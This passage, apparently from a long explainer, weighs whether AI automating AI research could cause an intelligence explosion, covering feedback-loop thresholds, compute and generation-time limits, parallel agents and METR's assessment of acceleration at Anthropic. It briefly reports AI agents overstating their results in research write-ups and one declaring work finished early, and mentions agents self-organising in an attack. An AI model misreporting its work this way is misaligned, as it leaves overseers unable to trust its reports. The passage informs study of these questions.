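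The threshold could also be lower or higher than 15%. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, whose estimate the paper lists, puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year rather than threefold. At that rate, with research inputs still tripling, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to a gain of 7% per point. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, and algorithmic progress has not sped up to match, the return is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

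Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026), a research group that assesses AI capabilities and risks, that the calibration is very loose and only a first draft. They do not think the evidence rules out a rapid and extended acceleration.

### Why Naam finds a much larger shortfall

The loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself, by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. In September 2026, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam put the figure at 5 to 10 times. He expects AI to progress very fast compared with almost any other technology, but he doesn't expect runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough.

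One of Naam's reasons is OpenAI's record of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models finished without human help only 86% of the time. From the models' benchmark results, Naam would have expected them to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about four hours, but on OpenAI's research tasks they reached that rate only at about 15 minutes. Naam acknowledges that the two kinds of task differ, but a sixteenfold gap is a good reason not to infer research ability from a benchmark.

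The shortfalls differ probably mainly because each side counts different things as research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues' fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate of how much AI speeds up their work. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, published in October, focuses on a figure much closer to research output. OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. Replacing 4 with 1.6 in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation lowers the gain from 9% to about 3% per point and raises the shortfall to about fivefold, the low end of Naam's range. A tenfold shortfall would mean that research effort had grown by less than 30% in total. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI's figure covers a different company and may not span the same 16 points.

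Another calculation gives about the same result. Cunningham and colleagues note that speeding up people's work raises total research effort by less, because labour is only one input. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises the total about 1.6-fold, which implies a shortfall of about five.

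The two results conflict less than they seem to. Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop would not pass the threshold even on the most favorable number available, while Naam tries to estimate how far below the threshold it is. Counting experiments probably understates the gain, since AI can also help researchers choose better experiments or drop bad ones early. But for the past two years, a shortfall of several times is more believable than one of 1.7 times.

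Naam also disputes the value of λ, the exponent that measures how much additional AI researchers contribute. In their toy model, Eth and Davidson assume that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. According to Naam, Alan Chan and colleagues assumed in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. That implies a λ of about 1.4, above the limit of 1 in Jones's model. Naam reviews experiments with groups of AI agents that suggest smaller gains. Additional agents solve many problems faster, but their ability to solve harder problems rises only with the logarithm of their number, or even more slowly. If AI research depends mainly on such hard problems, λ shrinks as the workforce grows and will eventually fall below β. If it consists mostly of many small, separate improvements, these experiments are much less informative.

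The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion by looking at spending. As Noahpinion reported in November 2026, they found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more research money than the last. Using an economic model of the loop, they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but rising costs per unit do not rule one out. The cost of chip progress rose for decades even though the return to research was nearly 5. Whether an explosion happens depends on how quickly the cost rises compared with the research effort that each improvement adds.

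### How the loop could cross the threshold, and fall back

The pace of progress is a poor guide to whether AI has passed the threshold. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently derived a similar condition. He divides the strength of the feedback loop by the rate at which research gets harder, and improvements amplify one another when this ratio is above 1. In his basic model, more money or staff speeds up progress without changing the ratio. A company can therefore improve its models very quickly while the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, and the loop can also pass the threshold some time before anyone notices an acceleration.

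Burtsev also shows why measurements at a single company may mislead. Suppose each laboratory's improvements help its own research too little to sustain the loop, but also help its competitors, whose improvements help it in return. The industry as a whole can be above the threshold even though every company in it is below. Feedback through other industries can add to this effect. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), model research in several sectors that raise one another's productivity, and find that automating research can offset diminishing returns to ideas.

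An acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of model training than others, which would produce growth spurts. As with the theorem prover, the gains end once the parts that AI cannot improve take up nearly all the compute. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as efficient. A shortage of compute for experiments could also weaken the loop if artificial researchers cannot make up for it by designing better experiments, a possibility Whitfill and Wu discuss in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

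Progress could still be fast even if p fell short of the threshold. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, argues that an automated researcher could do about fifty times as much work per week as a human one, because it works faster and around the clock. That would raise the starting speed but not p. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, so that p is 0.8 and each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. Replacing every human researcher with one of Patel's automated ones would still make progress about seven times as fast at first. If efficiency had been doubling every six months, it would double fourteen times in just under three years before progress slowed to its old pace. At that pace, fourteen doublings would have taken seven years.

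## How computing power, experiments and time limit the speed

Jones's equation, in the form used for AI, leaves out the chips that artificial researchers need to test their ideas and the time it takes to build a better model before it can help with the next one. A shortage of either could slow the loop even if a company's return to research were well above 1.

### Researchers without enough chips

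An AI laboratory tests many of its ideas by training models with and without them. As better software makes more artificial researchers available, they compete for the same chips to run experiments. How much this slows progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Fifty people with spades can replace an excavator, so the two are good substitutes, but extra bakers are of little use once the ovens are full.

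Economists define the elasticity in terms of prices. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and a laboratory responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a fixed supply of chips, but if it is below 1, research output has a ceiling. The table shows this for a company that adds researchers but no chips, using the standard formula with equal weight on labour and compute.

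| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No ceiling |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the history of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, with estimates of its staff numbers, wages, research compute and the rental price of its chips. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, so they could check how strongly the companies shifted towards it. They found an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour can replace compute quite easily, for instance if researchers design experiments more carefully and run fewer of them.

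Another estimate differs in one assumption, which is that researchers need a certain number of experiments close in size to the best current models, and not just a certain amount of computing. Such experiments get more expensive as the models grow. This estimate of the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

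The same history can support both results because computing got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive, even relative to wages. The laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. They were replacing labour with something cheaper if the relevant price is that of computing, but paying more for something they could not do without if it is that of near-frontier experiments.

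A fully automated loop can still sustain itself if the elasticity and the return to research are both above 1. If the elasticity is below 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, the extra researchers soon stop helping. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as the technology advanced. But a fixed team of human researchers would then also make progress faster and faster, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

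Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The higher estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing in another way. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the dividing line.

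According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the evidence on compute is mixed; the limited data suggest that software alone could not drive an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but it is unclear whether they do. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, also treat compute as only a possible bottleneck. They ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI models, which would replace the assumed one-third with a measurement. Companies may not want to share such details. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

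How much computing power limits the speed of progress depends heavily on whether small experiments are a reliable guide to large models. A laboratory that can trust tests at a thousandth of full size can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-sized run. Whitfill and Wu treat the ability to predict large results from small tests as fixed. If artificial researchers became better at this than people, they would in effect get more experiments out of the same chips. That would not help with ideas whose effects appear only in very large models.

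AI would speed up research even with a severe shortage of compute. With an elasticity of 0.5, output in the table still almost doubles. After that, output can grow only about as fast as the company adds chips, and AI companies have been adding them very quickly.

### The time each round takes

Generation time is how long one round of the loop takes, from one AI system to the better one it helps to make. Jones's equation has no generation time because it treats improvement as continuous, with every gain immediately speeding up research. But a laboratory has to finish a model before it can use it. In the Forethought paper on intelligence explosions, Toby Ord worked out what changes when the gains arrive in steps.

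Ord's theorem says that growth of this kind has a vertical asymptote if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period.
- The gains add up to more than any finite amount.

If each round of improvement takes at least three months, at most forty rounds can finish within ten years. Each adds a finite amount, so capability after ten years is finite. The same reasoning applies to any other date, so the capability curve has no vertical asymptote, however large each gain is.

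Growth can still be much faster than exponential. If capability starts at 1 and increases by its own square every three months, it rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 over fifteen months. Exponential growth would multiply it by the same number each time, but here the multiplier rises from 2 in the first step to 1,807 in the fifth. If the same feedback worked continuously, capability would reach infinity at the end of the first three months. With three-month steps it stays finite, but competitors would still face a more than three-million-fold increase in fifteen months.

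Small gains per round are enough for an asymptote if the rounds shorten quickly. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years, and adding a single point per round takes the total to infinity in that time. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total length has no limit, and no amount of growth per round can produce an asymptote.

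Ord uses a simple example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI takes over the work of improving it. After the first doubling, the AI works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, computing speed goes to infinity at year 4.

If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four still take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, or 3.75 years in total. After that, the rate stays at four doublings a year.

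| Year | Speed with a doubling every two years | Speed with shrinking doublings and a three-month floor | Speed with no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | Infinite |
| 5 | 5.7 | 512 | – |
| 6 | 8 | 8,192 | – |

The last two columns are identical until year 3.75, so until then nobody could tell from past progress which curve they were on. Ord makes the same point about growth rates. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be faster than exponential, but this pattern has no asymptote. The outcome depends on how far the generation time can fall, and Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report theirs.

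Each round of AI improvement very likely has some minimum length. Eth and Davidson count the time needed to train each new generation and the limited compute for experiments as the two major obstacles to a software explosion. AI could make training faster, but not indefinitely. Ord therefore thinks it plausible that progress would start at today's human pace, speed up as AI shortened the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential and finally level off. With Solomonoff's numbers and a minimum of three months per round, the fast phase would bring a sixteenfold improvement every year. A firm may find that almost as hard to plan for as growth that approaches infinity within a finite time.

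### Software, chip design and chip factories

The minimum length of a round depends on what AI is improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops and gives a rough probability that each alone would make progress accelerate once AI had fully automated the work.

| Loop | What AI does | Time for one round | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
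| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training | About three months to train a leading model, less for fine-tuning | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better ways to make them | Many months to adapt factories and produce the chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories with robots | Years to build a factory | About 80% |

Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and at about 90% for all three loops together. These probabilities are judgements, and they leave out regulation and conflict. Forethought considers software, the fastest loop, the least likely to accelerate. Software improves only through new ideas, which get harder to find. The most likely to accelerate is the slowest loop, in which robots build both factories and more robots. It can grow without new ideas, because twice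 as many robots can build twice as many, as long as raw materials hold out.

The software loop contains shorter loops. Ord notes that an AI agent can redesign the program that surrounds its model in seconds, whereas improving the main phase of training takes months. At the other extreme, developing a successor to the machines that print today's best chips takes decades. The loop that takes seconds changes only a small part of the system, and Ord expects it to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same.

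The different feedback loops could also make progress uneven. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows down. Chip feedback loops later drive progress, slowly at first but eventually extremely fast. A firm that survived the burst could easily mistake the lull for the end of rapid progress.

### Running more agents at once

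A company that cannot shorten a round could try to get more done in it by running thousands or millions of agents in parallel. In the experiments Naam reviews, extra agents brought only logarithmic or weaker gains on harder problems. With logarithmic gains, each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds the same amount. If ten agents scored 5 points higher than a single agent on a test, a hundred would score 10 points higher, and a billion only 45 points higher.

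Each doubling of efficiency would then double the number of agents but add only a fixed amount to what they achieve. If every doubling takes, say, 20% more research than the last, that fixed gain is too small to sustain the loop in the long run. Naam concedes that the experiments are imperfect and too few.

The most striking evidence on the other side is OpenAI's solution of a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, for which about 10,000 agents worked at once during an 88-hour run. Naam objects that the number of agents doesn't show how much the additional ones contributed. Finding that out would require comparing the result with those of teams of a hundred or a thousand agents on the same problem.

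There are good reasons to expect a limit on how many researchers a project can use at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but they don't shorten any single experiment. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, since making the same discovery twice is worth almost nothing more than making it once. The limit rises only as the tools for dividing and combining researchers' work improve. If it rises as fast as the number of artificial researchers, the usual forecasts of an explosion are unaffected. If it rises somewhat more slowly, the explosion is slower. If it rises more slowly still, automation leads to faster exponential growth, but the growth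 rate does not keep rising.

The main weakness in Naam's case is also that the ceiling can rise. Copies of an AI model start with the same knowledge and need no years of education, so they may be much easier to coordinate than people. Each copy can also become more intelligent, which a count of agents does not capture. The early evidence may also come from badly organised teams. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) observed that many groups of agents relied on elaborate written instructions to work together, and predicted that this would not last. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message one another, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*. In the July attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents divided themselves into teams without being told to. In One Useful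 Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, a writer who teaches managers admits having wrongly expected that people would need to design such organisations carefully.

The speed also depends on the type of problem. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes Dwarkesh Patel, who compares AI research to the kind of mathematics in which great persistence turns up many easy results. Large teams are well suited to that kind of work.

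However, better cooperation could raise Naam's curves without changing their shape. Trammell expects a large jump when machines replace human researchers, but sees no reason to think the ceiling would then disappear. Hardly anyone has studied how fast it would rise. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far they get in a fixed time with different coordination tools. Until someone does this, forecasters should not count a million agents as a million additional researchers, or assume that agents will always cooperate as poorly as they did in the early experiments.

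### What physics rules out

No machine can become infinitely fast, but some measures of a machine's performance can reach infinity. Ord's example is the average time between mistakes, which becomes infinite when a system is right 100% of the time. An asymptote in such a measure would not mean that the system had unlimited intelligence, or even that it was as intelligent as a person.

Computing is still far from its physical limits. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about a millionfold before approaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing must use. Only about a hundredfold of this seems possible with the current type of chip. Chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and another billionfold using all the energy of the sun. Forethought also estimates, with very wide uncertainty, that software could become a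 trillion times more efficient. If the recent relationship between computing and capability continues, that gain would amount to only about four steps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

Progress may well stop before reaching these limits. Ord points out that the best possible neural network could be far less intelligent than the best possible machine, and that training data lack much of what people know but never write down. Even a perfect reasoner could not predict a chaotic system far ahead.

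Physics therefore rules out endless growth but allows a great deal of growth in a short time. In Solomonoff's example with the three-month floor, chips would reach the physical limit, a millionfold improvement, in less than eight years.

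## What has been measured inside AI companies

Measuring how much AI speeds up its own development takes data from AI companies. The fullest measurement so far comes from METR, whose researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal records. On 5 November 2026, they reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. However, AI agents usually get poor results when they do research without people.

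### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the long extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic progress, headcount, training compute, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and counts of code. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

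The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To detect acceleration, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores over time and compare their slopes. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, Anthropic had made about as much progress as it would have made in two at its old pace.

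Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It tentatively guesses that the use of AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Other causes, possibly including more hiring, probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

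METR saw no sign that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would seriously hold back AI progress in the following 12 months. This is some evidence against a chip shortage stalling the loop of AI improving AI, which could happen in theory. But METR has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, the cuts included estimates of how much training had sped up and how much progress came from compute, data and algorithms, as well as forecasts for future models and the analysis of several bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement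 reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic could remove evidence but not change METR's conclusions, which differed from the company's public account. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic said in an August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR read both the public and private versions of the report and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. The finding of a doubling should therefore be taken seriously, although outsiders cannot check much of it.

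### How the estimate changes with the models counted

The size of the acceleration depends on which models go into the calculation.

| Measurement | Models counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, in its technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic's, without the newest unreleased ones | 1.7 times the earlier pace |
| Anthropic's index, in METR's assessment | Anthropic's, with the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
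| Epoch's public index | The best released models from all companies | A steady 14 points a year since September 2024 |

Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz notes that, without the unreleased models, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise improved at their old rate. A single jump would be much weaker evidence of feedback than a lasting change in that rate.

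The recent acceleration disappears when other companies' released models are included. Epoch AI found that the best score from any company's model has risen in a straight line since September 2024. Catching up is easier than leading because others have already shown what works, and a company that is catching up will show faster progress even if the best score rises at a constant rate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to this effect.

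The straight line also starts late. A separate Epoch AI analysis going back to 2023 found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Anthropic's baseline begins in March 2024, before reasoning models appeared, so part of the company's later speed-up may be the same improvement reaching its models late. METR warns that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow.

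Neither objection refutes METR's result. Epoch's line leaves out the unreleased models, where Anthropic's acceleration is clearest, and METR had evidence about the causes that is not public. But a doubling at one company does not mean the whole industry has seen one. The forecasting company FutureSearch points out that Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

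### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra estimated how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

Cotra starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Researchers improve only the algorithms. If both factors triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At twice the pace, it would grow 81-fold. If training compute still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is three triplings in a year instead of one. The required speed-up is smaller if algorithms normally contribute more than compute. Cotra puts it at roughly 2.5 to 3 times, then widens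 the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

If there is no more compute for experiments than there would have been anyway, effective labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour.

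Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute made up for this and kept progress steady. Staff numbers are still growing at about the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold progress at the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, the speed-up would be perhaps tenfold, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

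A tenfold speed-up is equivalent to giving each researcher ten working days for every day that passes. This differs from replacing each researcher with a team of ten, since ten people get in each other's way. Researchers at Redwood Research, who use the same measure, say a fourfold speed-up means that a company would be equally happy keeping its AI or having no AI and staff who did everything four times as fast.

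The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. Suppose AI caused all of the acceleration and compute normally supplies between a third and a half of the growth in effective compute. If progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, the first two steps of the calculation require a 2- to 3-fold speed-up of researchers. If it is 3 times as fast, they require a 16- to 25-fold speed-up. METR considers both rates plausible.

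The result also depends on the equal weights. If labour accounts for only a third of research output, doubling or tripling algorithmic progress takes 8 to 27 times the labour. If it accounts for two-thirds, about 3 to 5 times is enough. The formula also assumes that labour can replace experiments fairly easily. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a 2.5-fold speed-up would be impossible without more experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but the public version leaves open whether compute for experiments grew faster than before.

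Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff report about themselves. OpenAI's 1.6-fold rise in experiments per researcher suggests a much smaller gain, though the comparison is rough. A tenfold gain is possible, but METR's data do not establish it.

Cotra then considers what happens if the gains compound, with better models speeding up researchers further, who then produce the next models sooner. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation "implies superintelligence within a year". Simple arithmetic can produce such a short period. Anthropic has just made two years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, in twelve months. If the pace now doubled, the next two years' worth would take six months. If it doubled again after each such step, the following steps would take three months, then six weeks, and so on. All these future steps together would fit into one year.

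If the current pace holds, the coming year will bring only another two years' worth of progress, measured at the pace before October 2025. METR's central estimate compares one slope before that month with one slope after it, the pattern a single change of pace would produce. Its researchers also saw evidence that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, but they treat this as one reason they might be underestimating the acceleration, not as an established trend.

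The extrapolation could be wrong for several reasons. The gain from each new model might be too small to make up for ideas getting harder to find, which would leave the loop below its threshold. Training runs and experiments might not get shorter, however fast the researchers work. Part of the doubling might have come from catching up, which a company can do only once. AI might keep improving at tasks with clear answers while people still have to choose the research questions.

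The estimate matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is the plausible cause. The company said in a securities filing that it might imminently reach this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Cotra's conclusion is less certain than METR's estimate of a doubling, because METR's baseline may have been unusually slow, whereas the policy uses the fastest earlier rate.

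### AI agents doing research alone

METR's interviewees said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by making fully autonomous contributions. Tests of autonomous research mostly agree.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the human method's improvement, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. The standard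 was high, since most human research projects don't produce a technique worth publishing either. The test also covered only one technique, which is a small sample.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more freedom in July 2026. They assigned the central questions of two unpublished AI papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, one question per agent, and had the papers' original authors review the results. Each agent had six days, web access, computing time and $3,000 to spend on AI models. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The researchers checked the findings with a separate run using GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

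The agents handled the engineering well. They read the literature, set up the computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments without help. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, written by members of the team for AI as Normal Technology, attributes most of their failures to poor judgement. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Their own automated reviews found many of the faults that human reviewers later identified, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Neither used even half its budget, and one declared the work finished seven hours early.

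Two papers are too few to support a general conclusion. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the failures may come from the software around the model, which controls how an agent plans and budgets its time. Even so, an agent that ignores serious criticism and leaves most of its money unspent is not close to running a laboratory.

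In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In about two years, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used this contest to compare the cost of further improvements by people and by AI. People spent about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The best agents were more cost-effective than people only on budgets up to about $3,300.

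Records of everyday work suggest that long projects remain difficult. According to Naam, models at Google succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that would take a person about nine minutes, compared with 15 minutes at OpenAI. An estimate based on benchmarks would have been 41 times higher. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own office in November, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees. An AI that fails such tests when working alone can still save an expert a lot of time, because the expert directs it and catches its mistakes.

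### Why code counts and staff surveys are weaker evidence

AI companies often support claims of acceleration with figures on code. Anthropic has cited the share of code that Claude writes and an eightfold rise in code per engineer, but it warned that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. More code can mean longer code, or code for projects that nobody would previously have thought worthwhile.

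Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate how the eightfold rise affected research. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the models imply that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers slightly more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and even if he is right, the increase is well short of Cotra's ten.

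Anthropic's other published results are more impressive, but they measure how well its models do particular tasks. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test of how much a model can speed up some training code, the speedup rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The laboratory as a whole speeds up by less than that, because running this code is only one of many things that take time.

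Staff surveys are meant to measure the effect on the whole job. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally, since colleagues still wait for experiments, decisions and one another. In an earlier review of a February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because so few people took part.

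METR's own research found that such impressions can be far from the truth. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR studied 16 developers working on software they knew well, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. According to IBM's account, the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

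The slowdown is weak evidence about today's far better models. The misjudgement is more relevant, because the developers did not know whether AI was helping or hindering them, and their estimates were off by a factor of roughly 1.5. An error of that size would reduce Anthropic's twelvefold gain to about eightfold, which would still be large. But nobody knows whether the error stays the same as the tools improve.

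In a later survey by METR (2026), estimates of AI's benefit depended heavily on the question. Participants said that AI had tripled their speed but had increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. This may be because people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Participants also recalled that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, although the trial with models from about that time had found that AI slowed experienced developers down.

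### How far the evidence reaches

The weakest of the four claims people make about a singularity, that AI helps to build AI, is now well established. METR's assessment makes the next claim, self-sustaining acceleration, more plausible than it was a year ago. The assessment does not establish that claim, because Anthropic's training compute and staff both kept growing, although compute grew no faster than before.

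An intelligence explosion would require further increases in quick succession after a doubling of pace. Another measurement in 2027 like METR's, with the inputs made public, could show whether those increases are happening. No such measurement could establish a vertical asymptote, where growth becomes infinite at a finite date, as Solomonoff's example of shrinking doublings illustrates.

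## The dates that have been proposed

Several well-known forecasters brought their dates forward within days of METR's report in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had doubled. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), people who fear an AI takeover used to place their worst fears perhaps a decade away and now place them in the next few years. Other published dates run into the next century. The dates vary partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they are dating different events.

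### What the forecasts are about

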